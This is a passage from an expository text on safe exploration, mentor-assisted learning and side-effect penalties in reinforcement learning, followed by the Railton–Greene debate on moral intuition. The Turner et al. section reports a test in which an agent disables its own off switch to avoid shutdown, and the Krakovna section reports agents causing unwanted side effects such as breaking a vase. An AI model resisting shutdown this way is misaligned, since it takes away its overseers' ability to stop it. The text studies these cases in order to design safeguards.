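### Exploring until something goes wrong

An agent has to explore a great deal to be sure of eventually doing as well as it still can in every environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents with this guarantee, which are called asymptotically optimal. In any environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected return eventually approaches the best return still available from its current situation.

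"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proves that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't reach any dangerous state has probably lost many other abilities too.

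The proof starts with something the agent has stopped trying. One more attempt might lead to the highest possible reward forever. A computer could simulate a world where it does, and the agent's experience so far would be exactly the same in that world. An agent that is optimal in every such world must therefore keep trying everything, including long sequences of actions. If one sequence has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and this chance approaches 0 as the attempts continue.

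The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly the highest reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also applies only to agents that rule out no computable world in advance. Practical agents rule out many of these worlds and eventually stop exploring, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but they may miss the better room.

It can be sensible for an agent to stop testing an action. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while another gives 0 at first but may start giving 1 at some unknown time. An agent that weighs the possibilities by their probabilities should test the second action at the start. But if a test at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another test would then give up 0.5 for an expected gain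 of about 0.05. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but he could never settle the question without jumping.

Their own agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its rate of handing over control falls to 0. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares with traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps. Its exploration is safe, but it could still enter a trap when choosing its own actions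 based on a mistaken belief.

### What a mentor can guarantee

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when an agent with a mentor can avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor does. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either picks an action or asks the mentor to pick. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs.

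| Payoffs over 1,000 rounds | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in every round | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 in every round | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 0 in one round, 1 in all others | 0.999 | 0 |

The second agent has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe and the third is certain to cause one, even though all three look nearly perfect by the per-round average. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's, and they require the total regret, not just the average per round, to approach 0 as T grows.

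The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality, people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices, so it has no rewards to calculate a TD error from.

To apply the mentor's answers to other inputs, the agent assumes local generalisation, which means that if the mentor's action is safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for similar inputs. More exactly, copying the mentor's answer from another input changes the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

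Even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, the general result is that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if its rate of asking falls to 0 as T grows.

For example, suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and a separate coin toss decides which. An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it takes the risky action in about 450,000 rounds. With L = 1, each risky action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of getting through all those rounds safely is about 1 in 77,000.

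The mentor in this example follows a rule with 10,000 unrelated parts. The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies that an ordinary online learner could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. Specifically, either the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have a finite VC dimension and the inputs must not be too concentrated on particular values. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the policies in the class can produce. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach 0 as T grows.

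The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor, and usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It asks the mentor in a small random share of rounds, and whenever the mentor has never recommended the proposed action for a similar enough input. The weights keep mistakes infrequent, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each mistake.

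### When a mistake changes everything that follows

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it doesn't count the loss from ending up in a worse situation than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper counts this loss by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state and letting each one's own actions determine the states it reaches next. If the mentor opens the good door and the agent opens the other, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1. The agent gets no resets, there can be infinitely many states, and the agent has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe.

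Under assumptions similar to those in the 2024 paper, the average regret per step and the rate of asking still approach 0. This is a strong result for early traps. If an agent has a probability p of soon entering a trap that reduces its reward by 1 per step, its expected regret is about p per step, so the average can approach 0 only if p also approaches 0.

The proof splits regret into a part that comes from being in worse states than the mentor would be in and a part that comes from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense limits the first part, because it keeps the agent's states close to those the mentor would have reached.

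The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. Over T steps, the bound on the number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the agent could ask for help in about 3% of a million steps if n is 1, but in 53% if n is 10. With ten dimensions, the bound would not fall to 10% of steps until the run reached 10²² steps. An agent might need fewer questions in practice, especially if it started with recorded data.

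Both papers assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, is available at every step, and answers before the agent acts. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the guarantees only bring the agent close to the mentor's performance, so they offer no protection if the mentor causes catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build a high-stakes application if no available mentor is almost always safe.

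The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built yet. In both papers, as in MONA, much of the foresight comes from someone other than the agent.

An agent without a mentor might still learn from non-catastrophic accidents. The 2025 paper gives the example of someone who becomes more careful with food after serious food poisoning, though its model doesn't cover such learning. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring may lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck.

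### Pricing a known catastrophe

Value functions handle irreversibility very well if the agent already knows where the trap is and how its actions lead there. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) calculates exact values for a simple example. The state is a number, like a gambler's remaining money, and the reward is the change in that number. If the state falls to 0 or below, the agent suffers a permanent catastrophe.

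In one setting, the safe action always adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and subtracts 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. An agent that considered only the next reward would take the risky action everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a value of −100 for the catastrophe, the optimal policy takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, where a loss of 30 would cause it, and the risky action further away. The reward has no term for caution, so this behaviour comes entirely from the values of later states.

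Correct values can favour the risky action. In another setting, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and subtracts 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. The agent will eventually be ruined whatever it does. In the 16 states nearest the catastrophe, the safe action leads straight to it, so the optimal policy takes the risky action, which may delay it.

Chen also trained a Q-learning agent. After 500,000 runs, its values had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones in the first setting and 1.00 in the second, and it reproduced the main features of the optimal policies. (A correlation shows that two sets of values rise and fall together, not that they are equal.)

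But each run ended when the agent reached the catastrophe, and the next began from a random state. In the second setting, the agent started with at most 1,000 and lost at least 16 per step on average, so nearly every run must have ended in catastrophe. The test is good evidence that values learned by TD can account for a catastrophe that is permanent within a run, but an agent with only one run couldn't have learned them this way.

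### Immediate penalties for lost options

When nobody knows which outcomes would be catastrophic, a designer can instead give the agent an immediate penalty for closing off options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose one such penalty. Let R(x; y) be the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from state x to state y. (Another version also discounts for the time it takes.) The penalty for being in state s is then:

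d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all N states y. The baseline b is a comparison state, such as the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the last step. The agent receives the ordinary reward minus βd, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

In one test grid, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Suppose ten states would be reachable if the agent did nothing. Nine remain reachable after the push to the right, but only four after the push into the corner. The penalty is β times the fraction of states lost, so it is 0.1β for the push to the right and 0.6β for the push into the corner. If the longer route's extra steps reduce the reward by 2, the agent still takes that route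 whenever β is above 4.

A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, fails in this grid. The agent can push the box back from the right, but then it stands on the other side of the box. It therefore can't restore the original arrangement after either push, so both pushes get the maximum penalty. In the experiment, an agent with this penalty pushed the box into the corner, while relative reachability produced nearly optimal behaviour.

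Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, build a similar penalty from value estimates. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer adds a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and the agent learns action values Qᵢ for each of them. If ∅ means doing nothing, the reward for action a in state s becomes:

R(s, a) − λ Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

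An action that makes many other goals much harder or much easier to achieve gets a large penalty. In the experiments, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough, which suggests that very different goals often depend on the same options.

Both penalties depend heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a different problem with each obvious choice:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
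|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a person can't eat it, because eating it is irreversible |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks after all |
| The state if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent puts a vase on the belt without penalty, because it breaks only later |

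Turner and colleagues found the problem of delayed effects in a test with an off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although disabling the switch prevents a shutdown that would have lost the agent 250. An agent without a model of its world failed this test. They solve the problem by using a model to simulate several steps of doing nothing after each option, which adds look-ahead to the immediate signal.

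Doing nothing can also cause harm, as when a driver does nothing on a winding road and the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving such a car would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash in the do-nothing baseline would have spilled it anyway. Their exact method is also impractical beyond small grids because it compares every pair of states.

The strength of the penalty, λ, is also hard to choose. In Turner and colleagues' tests, agents with λ above 1 never finished the task. Reaching the goal earned 1 but ended the run, which reduced every auxiliary value to 0 and gave a penalty of λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is in use and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but such a limit is of little use when the first undesirable outcome ends the run.

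These penalties also require knowledge of what each action leads to. Krakovna and colleagues' agents used their own moves over 10,000 runs to learn which states were reachable, and Turner and colleagues' agents learned the auxiliary values over 6,000. They could push a box into a corner in one run because it was reset for the next. An agent in front of the two unlabelled doors has no such experience, so it has no basis for penalizing one door more than the other.

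## Moral intuition as learned value: Railton and Greene

People judge many acts right or wrong before they have worked out the consequences, and they often can't say why. Philosophers disagree about how far to trust these moral intuitions. If experience shapes them, the disagreement is partly about whether a judgement built from past cases can replace thinking through a new case.

### Railton's case for trusting intuition

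In 2014, Peter Railton illustrated his defence of intuition with a fictional trial lawyer. The psychologist Joshua Greene retells the story in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017) before disputing what follows from it. The lawyer is defending a client against a murder charge. Her evidence is overwhelming, but she has a growing sense that she isn't reaching the jury. She gives up her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling draws on years of experience with people and courtrooms, though at first she only dimly understands what it means.

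In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2016) explains where such feelings might come from. He argues that the brain builds models of what causes what and how good or bad the results are, and corrects these models when their predictions are wrong. On his account, an intuition is the conscious result of a calculation that people mostly can't observe. Native speakers similarly hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks.

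Some of Railton's evidence comes from animals. When a rat reaches a fork in a maze it has explored, activity in its mental map spreads down both paths before it chooses. While it rests, the map begins to include short cuts it has never taken. Much of the intuition that Railton defends is therefore look-ahead that happens without conscious thought, rather than a stored value, so his defence doesn't require stored values to replace look-ahead.

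Railton applies this view to a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn the siblings, but the reasons people give, such as birth defects, often don't fit the story. Haidt attributes the condemnation to automatic disgust. Railton replies that the siblings took a reckless risk with their relationship, and that people may sense this even if they can't put it into words. A good value estimate reflects how such choices usually turn out, so one lucky result shouldn't change it much.

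### Why pushing feels worse than pulling a lever

In 2013, the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently proposed that moral judgement uses both stored values and look-ahead. Their theory offers an explanation for two well-known dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In Switch, a bystander can pull a lever to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people would pull the lever but wouldn't push the man, although either act kills one person to save five.

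On Cushman's account, people have learned from experience and observation that violent pushes hurt others and lead to punishment. Pushing therefore has a negative stored value, which doesn't change even in a story where the push will save five lives. Pulling a lever has no such history, so people judge it by looking ahead to its consequences.

Railton describes several findings that fit this account. People dislike performing acts that merely look harmful, such as hammering on a trouser leg that they know contains only a plastic pipe, or firing a fake gun at an experimenter's face. They expect no harm, so the aversion seems to be to the act itself. Experiments also suggest that Footbridge feels so much worse than Switch because it involves using one's own muscles against the victim. When people have to do another mental task while judging a case, they make fewer judgements based on weighing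 good and bad effects, as one would expect if look-ahead takes effort.

Railton finds the theory promising but raises two difficulties. One is that stored values should change with experience. Out of habit, he flips the light switch at the top of his cellar stairs even when he is going to replace the burned-out bulb, but he would lose the habit after several weeks without a working light. Yet philosophers who have thought about trolley dilemmas for years still feel that pushing the man is worse.

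Thinking about Footbridge produces no real outcomes, while everyday life keeps confirming that violent pushes do harm. A TD learner with the same experience would also keep its negative estimate, which weakens this objection. The objection is stronger if imagining the rescue updates stored values, as replay does in Dyna.

The other difficulty is a dilemma that Railton calls Bus. A suicide bomber runs towards the closing doors of a crowded bus just as a passenger and a large man are getting off. If the passenger pushes the large man onto the bomber, the large man and the bomber die. Otherwise, the bomb kills the bomber and five people on the bus. In an informal poll of 42 of Railton's students, 70% said they should push and 28% said they shouldn't. If a stored aversion to pushing settled such questions, we would expect most of the students to have said no.

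Railton acknowledges that Bus differs from Footbridge in many ways. Greene suggests that the push may trigger the same aversion in both dilemmas, but that people override it more easily in Bus. Stored values can also depend on the situation, and pushing someone into an armed attacker may count as a different situation from pushing someone off a bridge. But a theory is hard to refute if its defenders can always redefine the situation, and Jeong made the same criticism of TD models of dopamine.

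### Greene's reply

Greene agrees that learned intuitions can be intelligent, and he thinks the lawyer had good reason to trust hers. His argument is about where such trust should end:

1. A learned intuition is reliable only if the learner had representative data and a good trainer.
2. In public moral controversies, people's intuitions often come from a bad trainer.
3. In unusual dilemmas, people's intuitions come from unrepresentative data.
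4. The main purpose of moral philosophy is to resolve moral disagreements and puzzles, which typically involve controversies or unusual dilemmas.
5. Moral philosophers should therefore rely less on intuition and more on explicit reasoning about consequences.

Greene doesn't defend the fourth step, and he notes that many philosophers reject it. Aristotle and Kant, for example, mostly tried to describe or justify moral views that people around them already held.

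Data are representative if the cases someone learned from resemble the cases they will face. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare a person for the Mediterranean, but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. The trainer is whatever supplies the feedback, and it is good if the feedback matches our values. Representative data correspond to premises 3 and 5 of the argument about foresight, and a good trainer corresponds to premise 4. Greene counts evolution and culture as slower forms of trial-and-error learning, so the same requirements apply to innate fears and inherited customs.

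Greene argues that a system can learn from a lifetime of varied experience and still make such crude mistakes, because an intuition can be flexible while it forms but inflexible when a person uses it. Thousands of experiences may have shaped someone's horror at pushing a man off a bridge, but the horror is already there when they consider Footbridge. They can override it, but they can't make it disappear by reminding themselves that the push will save five people. Similarly, some rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

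This answer works best for stored values, whereas Railton thinks many intuitions come from unconscious models. Greene responds that such models would be inflexible too. If the rules of grammar changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong, while a driver who hears that an event has moved can change route immediately. Grammar may be unusually inflexible, however. Greene also writes that a rat with a mental map can adjust to a newly blocked passage by updating the map, and he presumes the rat does this without conscious reasoning. So unconscious models can adapt to some new facts, but whether moral ones do is an open question.

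### Bad trainers and bad data

Greene thinks moral intuitions work fairly well within a group. Children learn not to hit, steal or lie, and the feedback they get helps them cooperate. But in disputes between groups, each side gets its feedback mostly from its own members. Someone whose friends all doubt climate change learns that believing in it isn't very rewarding.

For example, suppose two people grow up in different towns. Condemning a certain practice earns approval in one town and disapproval in the other. Both people learn to predict their neighbours' reactions perfectly, and they become confident of opposite conclusions. As with any misspecified reward, their prediction errors don't reveal the mistake.

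Greene also changes the story of the trial lawyer by giving her an opponent with even better social instincts, who subtly appeals to the jury's racial prejudice until it convicts an innocent man. Both lawyers have learned to persuade people, and this skill doesn't depend on being morally right.

He adds that when moral intuitions conflict, at least half of them must be wrong. That is true if we count two contradictory positions, but not necessarily if we count the people who hold them. If 90% of people have the correct intuition about an issue, only 10% are wrong. We can infer from the disagreement that someone has learned badly, but not who.

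Railton explains some of the same prejudices differently. He thinks children learn implicit bias from an unrepresentative sample of society. He points out that members of a marginalised group often share the negative stereotypes about their own group, which loyalty to the group can't easily explain. The remedies also differ, because more varied experience can correct a bad sample, while more feedback from a bad trainer reinforces the error.

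Unusual dilemmas raise the problem of bad data more directly. In Footbridge, a violent push, which nearly always does harm, has the best possible result by stipulation. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 violent pushes do more harm than good. An intuition against pushing is then right in those 999 cases, and Footbridge is the one exception.

Greene uses this point to defend utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. Critics often object that utilitarianism would approve of something horrible in an imaginary case. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, considered a society in which slavery maximises happiness. Greene asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life in return for owning one for the other half. If nobody would, slavery could maximise happiness only in a world very unlike the one our intuitions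 about slavery come from.

But an intuition may be sensible in a real emergency because of uncertainty that the dilemma rules out. Nobody on a real bridge could be sure that the man's body would stop the trolley. If the probability that it would is p, pushing him saves 5p lives on average and kills one person, so it reduces the expected number of deaths only if p is above 20%. People can be badly overconfident about such plans, and a strong reluctance to kill protects against that mistake. Greene can accept this, since he thinks people should probably follow good moral habits most of the time. But he objects to using these habits in imaginary cases as evidence against a moral principle.

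### Which problems are unfamiliar?

In a 2014 version of his argument, Greene recommends conscious reasoning over automatic reactions for "unfamiliar" problems, those with which we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. He suspects that these include climate change, global poverty and trolley dilemmas. To apply this advice, people need to know when their experience is inadequate. Dale (2020) examines this version in *Neurons and normativity* and argues that people can't know this.

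Greene's example of an unfamiliar task is learning to drive. Dale points out that new drivers can already judge distances and coordinate their hands and eyes, and have usually spent years as passengers. An unfamiliar problem therefore can't be defined as one for which a person has no relevant experience. It also can't be defined simply as one with a new feature, because even the most routine decision has one. Dale finds no workable threshold in between, and he doubts that brain scans could provide one, because several of the regions that Greene associates with emotion or with reasoning seem to be involved in both.

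Familiarity also varies between people. The daughter of two climate scientists may have thought about climate change all her life, while her friend has barely considered it. Each person could try to assess their own familiarity, but Dale cites evidence that people understand their own minds poorly. He concludes that philosophers should abandon the concept.

The lack of a sharp threshold isn't a decisive objection. Fishing in the Mediterranean is clearly more like fishing in the Caribbean than ice fishing in Manitoba is, even if nobody can say exactly where the Caribbean lessons stop applying. Dale also counts thinking and talking about a problem as familiarity with it. But by the standard of representative data in Greene's 2017 paper, people need experience of how similar choices turn out. Someone can discuss climate change for thirty years without ever learning whether the policies they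 favoured would have worked.

Dale's point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. To judge whether the data behind an intuition were representative, a person has to know which experiences produced it. If the horror in Footbridge is a stored value for pushing, it is no evidence about a case where pushing is guaranteed to help. If it comes from an unconscious model that predicts the plan may fail, it is a warning worth considering in real life. Both would feel the same, so a person can't tell by introspection which one is at work. The advice therefore depends on the psychological question that Cushman and Railton disagree about.

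The same uncertainty affects Switch. Hardly anyone has diverted a trolley onto a person, so most people's relative calm about the lever is no better trained than their horror at the push. Dale notes that Greene himself accepts that the contrast between the two dilemmas doesn't show whether people react too strongly to pushing or too weakly to the lever.

### What can reflection correct?

Conscious reasoning also seems to depend on intuition, since the judgement that saving five people is better than saving one doesn't follow from any further calculation. Greene replies that this judgement gives value to a goal, and people can then work out which act achieves it in any situation. The horror at pushing one person to save five instead gives value directly to an act. If the facts change, reasoning from the goal can immediately recommend a different act, but the horror stays the same.

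This explains why reflection handles new facts better, but it doesn't show that the goals are right. If evolution, culture and personal experience are all forms of learning, then the belief that everyone's happiness matters equally was also learned, and we can ask whether the process that produced it was a good one.

Greene's example of a bad trainer shows how far reflection can help. A rat's favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't detect. Neither stored values nor a mental map will save the rat, because nothing in its experience connects the food with danger. If it had a mental map and understood English, someone could explain that the food will kill it. But the explanation would work only because the rat already wants to live. If its training had left it indifferent to death, it could understand the explanation and still eat the food.

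For the same reason, look-ahead doesn't by itself lead to utilitarianism. Greene argues that people arrive at consequentialism, the broader view that only consequences ultimately matter, when they apply look-ahead to the first principles of morality. But look-ahead needs only some way to rank possible futures, and a person could rank a future in which they have killed someone below one in which a trolley has killed five. They could predict every consequence correctly and still refuse to push. Greene could object that their ranking is just the old aversion to pushing in another form. He would then have to show where the ranking came from, and the goal of maximising happiness would have to pass the same test.

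Longer deliberation doesn't necessarily remove bad intuitions either. Greene warns that people may compromise between good and bad intuitions, or follow whichever is strongest.

People can still reflect and use one learned value to correct another. Railton describes children who, from about age six, refuse to eat meat although their families eat it. They cite animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do. Presumably, they learned to care about suffering partly from their dealings with people, then applied that concern to a practice their families accept. But this requires at least one value that doesn't have the same error.

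New experience can sometimes correct intuitions when reflection doesn't. According to Railton, the most effective way to reduce implicit bias is for members of different groups to work together towards a common goal. This can reduce the bias even in people who continue to express prejudice. He explains the rapid change in attitudes to gay marriage in a similar way. As more gay people became open about their sexuality, other people realised that they already shared much of their lives with gay people.

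Greene finds this explanation plausible but suspects the case is unusual. Gay people are often born into families that are hostile to them, whereas a racially prejudiced white couple won't unexpectedly have a Black child. Groups that live apart have fewer chances to correct their intuitions about each other in this way, unless someone deliberately brings them together.
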